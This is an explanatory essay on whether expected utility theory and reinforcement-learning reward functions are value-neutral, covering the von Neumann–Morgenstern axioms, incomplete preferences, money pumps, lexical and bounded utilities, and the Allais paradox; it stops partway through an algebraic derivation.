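# Is expected utility theory value-neutral? How utility and reward representations build in value judgements

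## What expected utility theory claims, and four meanings of "value-neutral"

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Each possible outcome of an option has a number, called its utility. The option's expected utility is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome, and a person who follows the theory chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Economists have used the theory to explain, among other things, the demand for insurance, while philosophers discuss it mostly as a standard of rational choice. A closely related theory underlies reinforcement learning, in which engineers train an AI system to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

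Expected utility theory is usually presented as leaving values to the user. A monk and a gambler can both apply it, since each supplies their own utilities and the rest is arithmetic. Whether this makes the theory neutral, and how far, depends on which of at least four meanings of "neutral" is intended. Some of these claims of neutrality are much easier to defend than others, and distinguishing them requires a little of the theory's mathematics.

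### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

Expected utility theory starts from preferences. Most philosophers take a preference for A over B to be a judgement that A is more desirable, while many economists mean only that the person chooses A, or would choose it, when both are available. Decision theorists call an uncertain option a lottery and describe it by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. For example, leaving the house without an umbrella is a lottery whose possible outcomes are getting wet and staying dry.

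The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through that example with numbers. A walker puts the probability of rain at 0.6. Staying dry with free hands has utility 10 for her, staying dry while lugging an umbrella has 5, and getting wet has 0. If she takes the umbrella she gets 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it, the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. For a lottery L with outcomes o₁ to oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the general formula is

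EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

If we keep the walker's ranking of the three outcomes but change the numbers to 8, 4 and 2, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice reverses. The theory therefore needs the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order, and it isn't obvious what fact about a person could settle those sizes. Vilfredo Pareto and other economists of the early twentieth century thought that nothing could. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, explains the challenge by noting that a person's choices may show that she ranks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, but the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices no better than 100, 0 and −8.

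Frank Ramsey found the answer in 1926, and John von Neumann later rediscovered it. They looked at preferences over lotteries as well. We set two utilities by convention, say 0 for getting wet and 1 for being dry with free hands. We then ask the walker what chance of being dry with free hands, with a soaking as the alternative, would make a gamble exactly as attractive to her as carrying the umbrella for certain. If she says one half, carrying the umbrella has utility 0.5. The two sets of numbers above imply different answers to this question. In the original set, 5 is halfway between 0 and 10, so the walker wants at least an even chance of dry weather before she leaves the umbrella behind. In the altered set, 4 is a third of the way from 2 to 8, so she needs only one chance in three. The actual chance is 0.4, which falls between the two thresholds.

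### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

This way of measuring utility takes for granted that the walker values a lottery at the average of its prizes. The great result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), was to derive the averaging from conditions on preference alone. Write A ≽ B when a person finds A at least as good as B, A ~ B when she is indifferent, and pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The modern statement of the theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives it, has four axioms:

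- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The person can compare every pair of options.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. However bad C may be, a small enough chance of it can be worth running.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p. Whatever two lotteries have in common makes no difference to their order.

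The following theorem covers all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. A person's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). Results of this kind are called representation theorems. This one also assumes that the person treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. The textbook lists this "reduction" assumption as a fifth axiom, while the encyclopedia lists it as a technical assumption.

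In outline, the proof starts with the best and worst outcomes. By continuity, every outcome x is exactly as good as some gamble between those two, and u(x) is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence allows a person to swap each prize in a lottery for its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. The resulting compound lottery can end only in the best or the worst outcome, and the overall chance of the best is p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ), the expected utility. A larger chance of the best outcome is better, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility. The averaging therefore comes from assumptions about which swaps a person may make, and the proof gives someone who objects to a swap no reason to accept the average.

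Much of this depends on the independence condition, which is missing from the 1944 book. *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility* (Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues, 2016) credits John Nash and Jacob Marschak with stating it first, at about the same time.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were more candid about their assumptions than some later expositions. On completeness, they granted that it may be more realistic to allow for cases in which a person neither prefers one alternative nor finds the two equally desirable. A mathematical theory would still be possible, with a list of numbers in place of a single utility, but they thought it more complicated and less satisfactory and did not pursue it. They also considered whether someone might like or dislike the mere act of taking a chance. They replied that they had in effect defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical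 expectations is legitimate", so a separate utility of gambling could not be formulated without contradiction at that level of the theory. This should worry anyone who wants the theory to be neutral, because some people do care about the gamble itself, and the theory can represent this only if it can be written into the description of the outcomes.

### Why the scale is arbitrary and the gaps are not

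The theorem fixes the utility function only up to a positive affine transformation: multiply every utility by the same positive number, add the same constant to each, and the new function represents the same preferences. The reason is visible in the formula. Probabilities sum to one, so if every u(o) becomes a·u(o) + b, every expected utility becomes a·EU + b, and with a positive the order of the options stays put. In the umbrella case, with rain at 0.6:

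| Utilities | Wet | Dry, carrying | Dry, hands free | EU of taking it | EU of leaving it | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original u | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Take |
| 3u + 7 | 7 | 22 | 37 | 22 | 19 | Take |
| u squared | 0 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 40 | Leave |

Squaring the utilities of the outcomes preserves their order but reverses the advice. Squaring the expected utilities would leave the advice unchanged, because 25 is still greater than 16. HET Website's *The Early Debates*, a page on the history of economic thought, draws the same distinction. Any increasing transformation of the numbers on whole lotteries keeps the ranking, but only affine transformations of the numbers on outcomes preserve the averaging formula.

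Utility is usually compared to temperature. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" is meaningless on either scale, and so is "twice as much utility". Ratios of differences, however, stay the same when the scale changes. If the step from wet to carrying equals the step from carrying to hands free on one utility scale, the two steps are equal on all of them.

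### Coherence, ends and wellbeing

Thoma's *Decision Theory* describes a common view of what expected utility theory requires of people. On this instrumental view, rationality is a matter of taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. On a related reading, the axioms express what it is to have coherent ends at all. On either view, the theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but doesn't prescribe what anyone's ends should be. Thoma notes that for anyone who thinks some ends are irrational in themselves, the theory is therefore at best an incomplete account of practical rationality.

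The standard argument for transitivity is an example of this kind of criticism. Suppose a person finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. She starts with A, is willing to swap it for B and then B for C, and will pay a dollar to swap C for A. She then has A again and one dollar less. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The argument works whether A, B and C are cars, charities or anything else. Her preferences are flawed because they can leave her worse off by her own standards.

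Coherence and good means-end reasoning may not be the same requirement, though the theorem makes them look the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that preferences can be consistent in many ways, and that perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's ends.

Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, but in the theorem it is only a number that represents preferences. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, call the two meanings experienced utility, the quality of an outcome as pleasure or pain, and decision utility, its weight in a decision. The two can differ greatly. A father who would rather die than let his child die gives the child's survival the higher decision utility, though he would not be alive to experience it. His preference is compatible with expected utility theory, so the common complaint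 that the theory assumes selfishness rests on a misunderstanding of what the numbers represent.

The theorem doesn't even show that utility measures strength of desire. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, remark that one could represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, which wouldn't make it one. Similarly, someone whose preferences fit the axioms can be represented as maximising a certain utility function even if that function doesn't describe what goes on in her mind. Many decision theorists, whom Thoma calls constructivists, accept this and treat utility as only a convenient way of writing down preferences. Neutrality is easy to secure on that view, since a summary of someone's preferences adds no values to them. But reading the summary as a measure of how much good an outcome does the person goes beyond what the theorem proves.

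The same limit rules out comparing utilities between people. Suppose two travellers both prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and both find Bangkok exactly as good as a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75 for both. But in the encyclopedia's illustration, the range may run from living hell to a dream come true for one traveller, and from bad to quite bad for the other. Their preferences therefore give no basis for adding their numbers together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that they were considering only one person's utilities.

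### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by numerical feedback. At each step the system is in some state, such as a cleaning robot's position and the condition of the floor. It takes an action, and a reward function gives it a numerical reward. The return is the total reward over a course of behaviour, often with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ, the discount factor, is usually a little below one. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and training is a search for a policy with a high expected return.

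Reinforcement learning closely parallels expected utility theory. A whole course of behaviour corresponds to an outcome, its return corresponds to utility, and a policy is in effect a lottery over courses of behaviour. But while the theorem starts with preferences and uses numbers to summarise them, in reinforcement learning an engineer supplies the numbers, or trains a model to supply them, and the preferences the system acts on follow from those numbers. Whoever picks the numbers therefore settles how the system will trade one thing against another, even if nobody ever held a view on that trade.

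### Four neutrality claims and a test

Content neutrality is the claim that a person may rank any outcomes in any order. The theorem largely supports this claim, because every assignment of numbers to a finite set of outcomes yields preferences that satisfy the axioms. However, if "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" count as different outcomes, even a circular preference can pass as transitive. To prevent this, some philosophers would add a rule about which differences between outcomes a rational person may care about, and that rule would restrict the content of preferences.

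Structural neutrality is the stronger claim that the axioms exclude no reasonable values. Critics have disputed this for decades. Some goods seem impossible to compare, some duties seem to outrank any chance of a benefit, and fairness or safety can seem to be a property of a lottery as a whole. A defender can answer that the excluded values are unreasonable, but that is itself a value judgement.

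Even if the axioms admit every value worth admitting, a designer still has to write those values down in a particular formalism. Expressive neutrality is the claim that the formalism used in practice can state them. The theorem doesn't limit what an outcome includes, so an outcome can be an entire history. A reward function that scores only the present state and action is much narrower. It can't take into account a promise made yesterday unless the state records it.

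Neutrality in use is the claim that building the objective adds no value judgement of its own. For example, an engineer might write a program that reminds people to carry umbrellas. All the users agree that being dry with free hands is best and being wet is worst, so she sets those at 10 and 0. She also needs a number for carrying the umbrella. When the chance of rain is 0.6, the program sends a reminder if that number is 5 but not if it is 3. Both numbers fit the users' agreed ranking, so if she picks one without asking them anything further, the judgement is hers.

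A representational choice is any decision about how to write values down, including how to describe outcomes and which scale, weights or time horizon to use. Such a choice is harmless if changing it leaves every decision the same. Replacing u with 3u + 7 is harmless, but squaring u can change decisions. The test has to cover every decision because squaring u doesn't change all of them. If the chance of rain were 0.9, both the original and the squared utilities would favour taking the umbrella, so a designer who tested her program only in wet months would not notice the difference.

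The test also identifies changes that seem harmless by analogy but are not. Doubling every reward in a reinforcement learning problem doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking. Suppose a delivery robot can take one route in two steps for a total reward of 10, or another in five steps for a total of 8, without discounting. Adding 1 to the reward at each step makes the totals 12 and 13, so the slower route now ranks higher. The ranking would have stayed the same if both routes took the same number of steps, or if the engineer had added the constant once to each total. The affine result covers only constants that add the same amount to every total.

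A choice can fail the test without being a mistake or the designer's own value judgement. For example, the utility gap between carrying an umbrella and getting wet affects the decision, but a walker's preferences over lotteries can determine that gap. A choice is a problem when it changes decisions and nobody has consulted the people whose values the numbers are meant to represent, or when those people have no settled preference to report.

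## Incomparable goods and absolute priorities

The completeness and continuity axioms are good places to look for a counterexample to structural neutrality. Completeness excludes people who can't rank some pair of options, and continuity excludes people who think some wrongs are too serious to risk for a small benefit, however low the probability.

### Two careers and a small raise

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better to her, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career, say with another $1,000 a year, would be better than the clarinet career, and she doesn't think it is. Ruth Chang, who named this the small-improvement argument, applies it to careers in accounting and skydiving in *The possibility of parity* (2002). According to the Stanford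 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Duncan Luce published an earlier version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

The argument works because any improvement to one option, even a one-dollar raise, breaks an exact tie. Suppose she were indifferent between law and the clarinet. She prefers law with the raise to law without it, so by transitivity she would have to prefer law with the raise to the clarinet. If a $1,000 raise doesn't make her prefer law, she was not indifferent between the two.

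Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls her condition a preferential gap. He explains that the test of small changes matters because, if gaps and ties responded to every change in the same way, we could replace all of a person's ties with gaps without making her easier to exploit, and completeness would have no practical content.

The axiom also has little content for economists who equate preference with choice, since the person will end up in one career or the other. It restricts her substantially only if preferences are judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether, on that view, a person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality governs the judgements a person makes but doesn't require her to compare every pair. A weaker requirement, which goes back to Richard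 Jeffrey, is that she could fill in the missing comparisons without breaking any of the other rules.

Not everyone accepts that the careers are unranked. Perhaps one is better and she doesn't know enough to tell which. John Broome and others suggest instead that "better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that law is the better career. Chang thinks the two are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, whom we can compare for creativity although neither is more creative and they are not exactly equal.

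These disagreements matter a good deal to the theory of value, but less to someone who has to assign a utility to the clarinet career, because on all three accounts that person has no judgement that determines a single number.

A gap doesn't have to stop her from choosing. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other, and she can still do the second. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) likewise concludes that arguments of this kind need not reveal any problem for rational choice. The gap is instead a problem for a theory that describes her with one utility function.

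### Many utility functions in place of one

Gustafsson recounts a 1962 example from Robert Aumann that shows what happens when someone with a gap in her preferences tries to state her utilities. A person likes tea best, then cocoa, then coffee. She prefers cocoa to a lottery between tea and coffee if coffee is very likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is very unlikely. In between, there may be no exact chance at which she finds the two equally attractive, only a range of chances over which she has no preference. If coffee has a utility of 0 and tea has a utility of 1, and she has no preference when the chance of tea is between 40% and 70%, the utility of cocoa could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7.

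The main repair keeps all of these numbers by giving the person a set of utility functions instead of one. She finds A at least as good as B only if A has at least as high an expected utility on every function in the set. Where the functions disagree, she does not rank the two. The representation theorem in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) shows that, under a technical condition on the set of prizes, incomplete preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms have such a "multi-utility" representation. The set of functions is also unique in a precise sense, much as a single utility function is unique up to its scale.

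Two utility functions are enough to describe the choice of career, one that gives more weight to income and one that gives more weight to music. A third career, teaching, scores moderately on both.

| | Law | Law with the raise | Clarinet | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 6 | 6.1 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Second function | 4 | 4.1 | 6 | 4.8 |

Both functions rank law with the raise above law without it, but they rank law and the clarinet differently, even with the raise. The small-improvement pattern is therefore consistent, and the theory can represent someone with these values once it drops completeness.

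But the repair also involves judgements of its own, and a case devised by Caspar Hare shows one of them. Suppose a coin will decide her career. Under the first plan, she gets law with a raise if the coin lands heads and the clarinet with a raise if it lands tails. Under the second, she gets the clarinet for heads and law for tails, with no raise either way. If a raise adds 0.1 to the utility of either career on both functions, the first plan has an expected utility of 5.1 on each function and the second has 5, so both functions rank the first plan higher.

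Yet however the coin lands, she will not prefer what the first plan gives her to what the second would have given her. If it lands heads, for example, she gets law with a raise instead of the clarinet, and she can't rank those. Hare thinks she should take the plan with the raises. Someone who disagrees must reject more than completeness, because the unanimity rule still averages utility over outcomes for each utility function.

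Unanimity also gives her no guidance whenever the functions disagree, and decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. One rule excludes an option only if another is at least as good on every function and better on some, so it allows law, the clarinet and teaching. Isaac Levi's rule allows only options that come out best on at least one function, which excludes teaching. A more cautious rule, maxmin, picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. The lowest figures are 4 for law, 4 for the clarinet and 4.8 for teaching, so maxmin requires teaching, which Levi's rule excludes, and the set of functions does not determine which rule she should use.

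Another difficulty with maxmin is that its recommendation depends on how each utility function is scaled. Multiplying the second function by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents, but the lowest figures become 6 for law, 4 for the clarinet and 4.8 for teaching, so the rule recommends law. If we multiply the first function by ten instead, it recommends the clarinet. Rescaling makes no difference under unanimity, but under maxmin it can produce any of the three answers unless there is a reason to put the functions on a common scale. Such a reason would be a judgement about how much one way of valuing careers should count against another, which is the judgement the person was unable to make in the first place.

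### The money pump for completeness

Defenders of completeness argue that incomplete preferences can lead a person into a loss. Gustafsson's argument uses an apple and an orange, but it also works with the two careers. Suppose a person has an offer from a law firm and knows she can later exchange it for a place in an orchestra. If she does, she can then exchange that place for a job at the same firm on a slightly lower salary.

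She doesn't prefer the first law job to the orchestra, so her preferences don't rule out the first exchange. The cut in salary is too small to make her prefer the orchestra to the second law job, so they don't rule out the second exchange either. If she makes both exchanges, she ends up in the worse-paid law job when she could have kept the better-paid one. Gustafsson considers it irrational to do this knowingly.

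The argument is weaker than the money pump against circular preferences. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A prefers each thing she is offered to what she has. The person with two job offers has no such preference, and may well stop at the orchestra. Gustafsson calls money pumps like the one in the job example "non-forcing" and accepts that they would be poor schemes for an actual swindler.

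He therefore adds three further premises:

- If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still get. He calls this decision-tree separability.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what she will in fact choose later.

The first premise implies that one of the two exchanges is irrational. The second implies that it isn't the later one, since the better-paid law job is gone by then and she has no preference between the remaining options. So the first exchange is irrational, and the third premise implies that it would be irrational even if she would have stayed in the orchestra. Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires a kind of precaution, which here means keeping the law job. This requirement alone doesn't show that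 gaps are irrational, because a person can have a gap and take the precaution, but he uses it as a premise in his full argument for completeness.

The usual reply is that she can avoid the loss by remembering which options she has given up and never accepting anything worse than one of them. She may exchange the law job for the orchestra, but she will then refuse the worse-paid law job because she gave up a better one, so she keeps her gap and loses nothing. The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes a related plan, in which an agent looks at the whole series of offers in advance, chooses an ending in which nobody has exploited her, and sticks to the route that leads there.

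Both replies reject decision-tree separability. Under the memory rule, someone who had been in the orchestra all along could accept the worse-paid law job, but someone who had given up the better-paid one could not, even though both now face the same two options. Gustafsson objects that the job the second person gave up is a sunk cost, and that only the available options should guide her.

The objection isn't decisive. People usually complain about sunk costs when someone keeps spending on a failing project, but here considering the past saves her money. Broome gives a better reason for considering it. When she chose the orchestra over the law job, she also decided in favour of the orchestra over any worse law job. She may change her mind later, but she would then have to disown the first decision, since it would be puzzling to endorse both at once. Chang answers that when options are on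 a par, a person can commit herself to one of them, and the commitment gives her a new reason to stay with it.

*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to the claim, common in AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms. It points out that the conclusion of a money-pump argument, unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern result, is not a theorem, because it rests on substantive assumptions that may be false, such as separability.

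Some defenders of completeness think that anyone who accepts the memory rule has conceded their point. Once the person has chosen the orchestra and refuses the worse-paid law job, an outsider could describe her as if she had ranked the orchestra at least level with the better law job all along. That description fits her behaviour after the choice. But she could equally have kept the law job, and the outsider would then have given her a different ranking. Her choice created the ranking, so the ranking isn't evidence of how much she valued music against money beforehand. Even if the money pump shows that she must act consistently, it doesn't show that she already had an exchange rate between music and money, and anyone who assigns her one is adding to her values.

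### A finite penalty for violating a right

A person with absolute priorities has no trouble ranking options. She believes, for instance, that nobody may kill an innocent person whatever the benefit. The natural way to write this into a utility function is with a very large penalty. Let killing an innocent person cost L = 1,000,000, let some everyday benefit be worth b = 1, and let doing nothing have utility 0. If an action brings the benefit for certain and has a probability p of killing someone, its expected utility is

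b − pL = 1 − 1,000,000p.

This is positive whenever p is below b/L, which here is one in a million. At two in a million, the action has an expected utility of −1 and the theory forbids it. At one in two million, it has an expected utility of 0.5 and the theory recommends it. Raising the penalty to a billion only moves the threshold to one in a billion, and every finite penalty has some threshold. With the original penalty, two million benefits of 1 would together outweigh even a certain killing.

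Assigning an infinite penalty to killing doesn't capture the view that killing is absolutely wrong. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite loss is still an infinite loss, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing someone would count as exactly as bad as killing them for certain. Someone who thinks killing is absolutely wrong would reject this, because she thinks reducing the risk matters a great deal.

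The cause is the continuity axiom. Killing is worse than doing nothing, which is worse than having the small benefit. Continuity then requires some gamble between the killing and the benefit to be exactly as good as doing nothing, so there is some nonzero probability of killing at which the benefit is worth the risk. *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to a trivial preference. Anyone who prefers green socks to red ones must be willing to give up some small but real probability of immortality to get the green ones. The post does not treat accepting this as a requirement of rationality.

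### Lexical utilities and their cost

In a 1952 report for the RAND Corporation, the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what happens to the theory without continuity. *VNM expected utility theory* explains that each option then has a list of utilities instead of one. Options are compared on the first utility, and the second matters only if the first is tied, just as a dictionary uses the second letter of a word only when the first letters are the same. These utilities are called lexical, or lexicographic. The person who opposes killing could put the probability of not killing anyone first and all ordinary benefits second. No benefit would then outweigh an increase in the risk of killing someone, and a smaller risk would always be better than a larger one.

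However, the second utility hardly ever gets used. Driving to work carries some chance of killing a pedestrian, and so does having a parcel delivered. Two real options will almost never carry exactly the same risk, so almost every decision will depend on the risk alone. If one route to work has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone and another has a 1.01 in 100 million chance, she must take the first, even if it adds three hours to the journey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this difficulty for absolute prohibitions, which Frank Jackson and Michael Smith wrote about in 2006, and suggests that such moral theories may still need an account of how to rank acts under risk.

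The LessWrong post argues that because ties are rare, the first utility behaves almost exactly like an ordinary one, so a person who rejects continuity can usually apply the standard theory anyway. She can treat it as covering only "strong" preferences, those that are not negligible beside the most important things at stake in a given context. A preference for green socks then counts when the choice is between socks and ice cream, but not when lives are at stake. This approach depends heavily on the choice of context, because whoever decides that the possible outcomes include a death also decides that comfort and convenience will count only in a tie.

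The same problem has come up in public policy debates. Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches, and later Daniel Steel and Bartha, defended lexical utilities as a way to make the precautionary principle precise. Under this principle, governments should err on the side of caution when a catastrophe is possible, even if this lowers expected utility. H. Orri Stefánsson objected in 2024 that lexical utilities give too much weight to trivial differences when the harm comes in degrees, as it does in public health. Steel, Bartha and DesRoches replied in 2025.

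Defenders of continuity can reply more simply that nearly everyone already accepts it in practice. Many people say they would not risk death to gain $10, however small the chance. Yet the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny chance of death. This is a good argument against anyone who claims to put her own survival before every amount of money.

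The example of crossing the street for $10 has less force against an absolute right, because the person who crosses takes the risk herself and also gets the money, while rights are mainly about what we may do to other people. Most of us drive, which suggests that we also accept some small risks to others. But a critic of continuity could answer that a driver who considers the risk may decide that she should drive less, or may think the risk acceptable because other drivers impose it on her in return. Neither response shows that she would kill someone for some amount of money.

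The money-pump method also gives continuity its weakest support. According to its introduction, *Money-Pump Arguments* offers compelling arguments for the other axioms, but for continuity only one that is "almost a money-pump argument". Rejecting continuity may have unwelcome consequences, as the three-hour journey shows, but someone who thinks a life matters more than any number of hours can accept them without contradicting herself.

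### Tiny chances of enormous value

The four axioms don't settle the large question of whether utility must have an upper limit. When there are finitely many outcomes, it does, because the best outcome has the highest possible utility. But there may be no best outcome if it is always possible to save another life or add another year. Gustafsson's version of the theory covers this case, as long as each lottery has only finitely many possible prizes. The axioms then permit both a bounded utility function, which never passes some ceiling, and an unbounded one, which rises above every number.

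The two kinds of function can lead to very different recommendations. Suppose one person's utility for saving n lives is n, and another's is 1,000n/(n + 1,000), which rises with every life saved but never reaches 1,000.

| Lives saved | Unbounded utility | Bounded utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 999.0 |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 999.5 |

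Each of them can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a much larger number. The person with the unbounded function will take the chance if it would save more than a million people. However small the probability, she will let the one person die if the number she might save is large enough, even though she will almost certainly save nobody.

For the person with the bounded function, a one-in-a-million chance of any prize is worth less than 0.001, so she always saves the one life. But her function also has strange consequences. Going from one million lives saved to two million adds only about 0.5, roughly half the value of saving one person when nobody else is saved. She would also rather save 1,000 people for certain than have an even chance of saving a billion, since half of anything below 1,000 is below 500. With a higher ceiling, the same results would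 occur at larger numbers.

A ceiling can also express some priorities without lexical utilities. The philosopher James Griffin described a kind of priority in which enough of one good outranks any amount of another. If no benefit can be worth more than 1,000 and killing someone has a utility of −1,000,000, no benefit justifies an act that is certain to kill. Continuity still applies to risk, however, so a benefit worth close to 1,000 would justify taking almost a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing someone.

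People don't always know which kind of function their own preferences require. The LessWrong post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that he loves life "without limit or upper bound". He explained that no finite number of years N would make him prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to an 80% chance of living forever with a further 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years, which is an immensely long but finite time. If we set the utility of missing out on all of these at 0, his preference means that, for every N,

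0.800001 × u(N years) ≤ 0.8 × u(forever) + 0.000001 × u(googolplex years).

The right-hand side is a fixed number, so u(N years) has a fixed upper limit. If his preferences satisfy the axioms, his utility for finite lives is therefore bounded, although his words suggest the opposite. The post suggests a lexical ranking instead, with immortality first.

An unbounded utility function causes problems if lotteries can have infinitely many prizes. Suppose that, in a form of the St Petersburg paradox, a lottery gives a prize of utility 2 with probability 1/2, utility 4 with probability 1/4, utility 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. If removing the later prizes makes the lottery worse, then the full lottery is better than any lottery with a finite expected utility. By independence, even a tiny chance of playing it, with a terrible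 outcome otherwise, is better than any ordinary good. So no probability of playing it makes the gamble exactly as good as an ordinary good, which violates continuity. Someone who wants unbounded utility must therefore exclude such lotteries from the theory or give up one of these assumptions.

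## Attitudes to risk and the value of fair chances

Someone who accepts completeness and continuity can still object to how expected utility theory combines outcomes. Under the independence axiom, each possible outcome contributes to a lottery's value in proportion to its probability, regardless of what else might have happened.

The value of a good often depends on what else we have at the same time. A left shoe is worth much more to someone who also has the right one. But defenders of independence point out that two outcomes of a lottery never occur together. If a coin lands heads, nobody receives the prize for tails, so it is hard to see how that prize could make the prize for heads better or worse. Critics answer that a lottery can have features that none of its outcomes has, such as a guaranteed minimum, a wide spread or an equal chance for everyone, and that a reasonable person may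 care about them.

### Two ways to dislike risk

Expected utility theory allows people to be cautious. Most people would rather have $50 for certain than toss a coin for $100 or nothing, although the toss also pays $50 on average. The theory explains this with a curved utility function, in which the first $50 adds more utility than the second. If $0, $50 and $100 have utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5, which is less than the 0.7 from the certain $50.

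In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes two people who both take a certain $50 over a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, so a utility curve that flattens after $50 describes her well. Bob would get as much out of the second $50 as out of the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk ending up with nothing. His utilities for $0, $50 and $100 ought to be 0, 0.5 and 1, which would make the coin toss exactly as good as the certain $50. Expected utility theory can therefore represent his choice only by giving him a curve like Alice's.

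Philosophers who treat utility as a summary of preferences see nothing wrong with that, and a single choice doesn't distinguish Alice from Bob. But a curve that fits one choice also has implications for others, and the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that these can be strange. Suppose a person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If she maximises expected utility and her curve never bends upwards, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

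We can see why by dividing her possible wealth into steps of $110. Since she refuses the small bet, the next $110 is worth less to her than the last $100 she has. Earlier dollars are worth at least as much as later ones, so the last $100 is worth at most 100/110, or ten elevenths, of the last $110. Each step is therefore worth less than ten elevenths of the step below it. If the next step up is worth 1, then however many steps there are above her current wealth, together they are worth less than 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …, which sums to 11. The nine steps below her current wealth are worth more than 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹, or almost 15. Losing those nine steps, or $990, therefore outweighs any possible gain.

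Many people would refuse the small bet, but almost everyone would accept the large one if the prize were big enough. A defender of expected utility theory can answer that refusing the small bet at every level of wealth is unreasonable. That may be right, but the defender is then conceding that the theory can't represent these people as they are.

### Allais's two choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published a case in 1953 that makes no assumptions about the shape of anyone's utility function. A person first chooses between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble that pays 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. She then chooses between a 0.11 chance of 100 million and a 0.10 chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. We can picture both choices as a draw from an urn with 100 numbered balls:

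| Prize in millions | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky option | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer option | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the chance of 500 million in the second. Allais thought this was reasonable, and *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) sets out two of his explanations. One is that it is sensible to take a very large sum that is certain, however small the chance of getting nothing from the alternative. The other is that an extra 1% chance of nothing matters more in the first choice, where it is the only chance of getting nothing, than in the second, where it raises that chance from 89% to 90%.

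Suppose now that she maximises expected utility. Her first choice requires

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).

If we subtract 0.89u(100) from both sides and add 0.89u(0), we get

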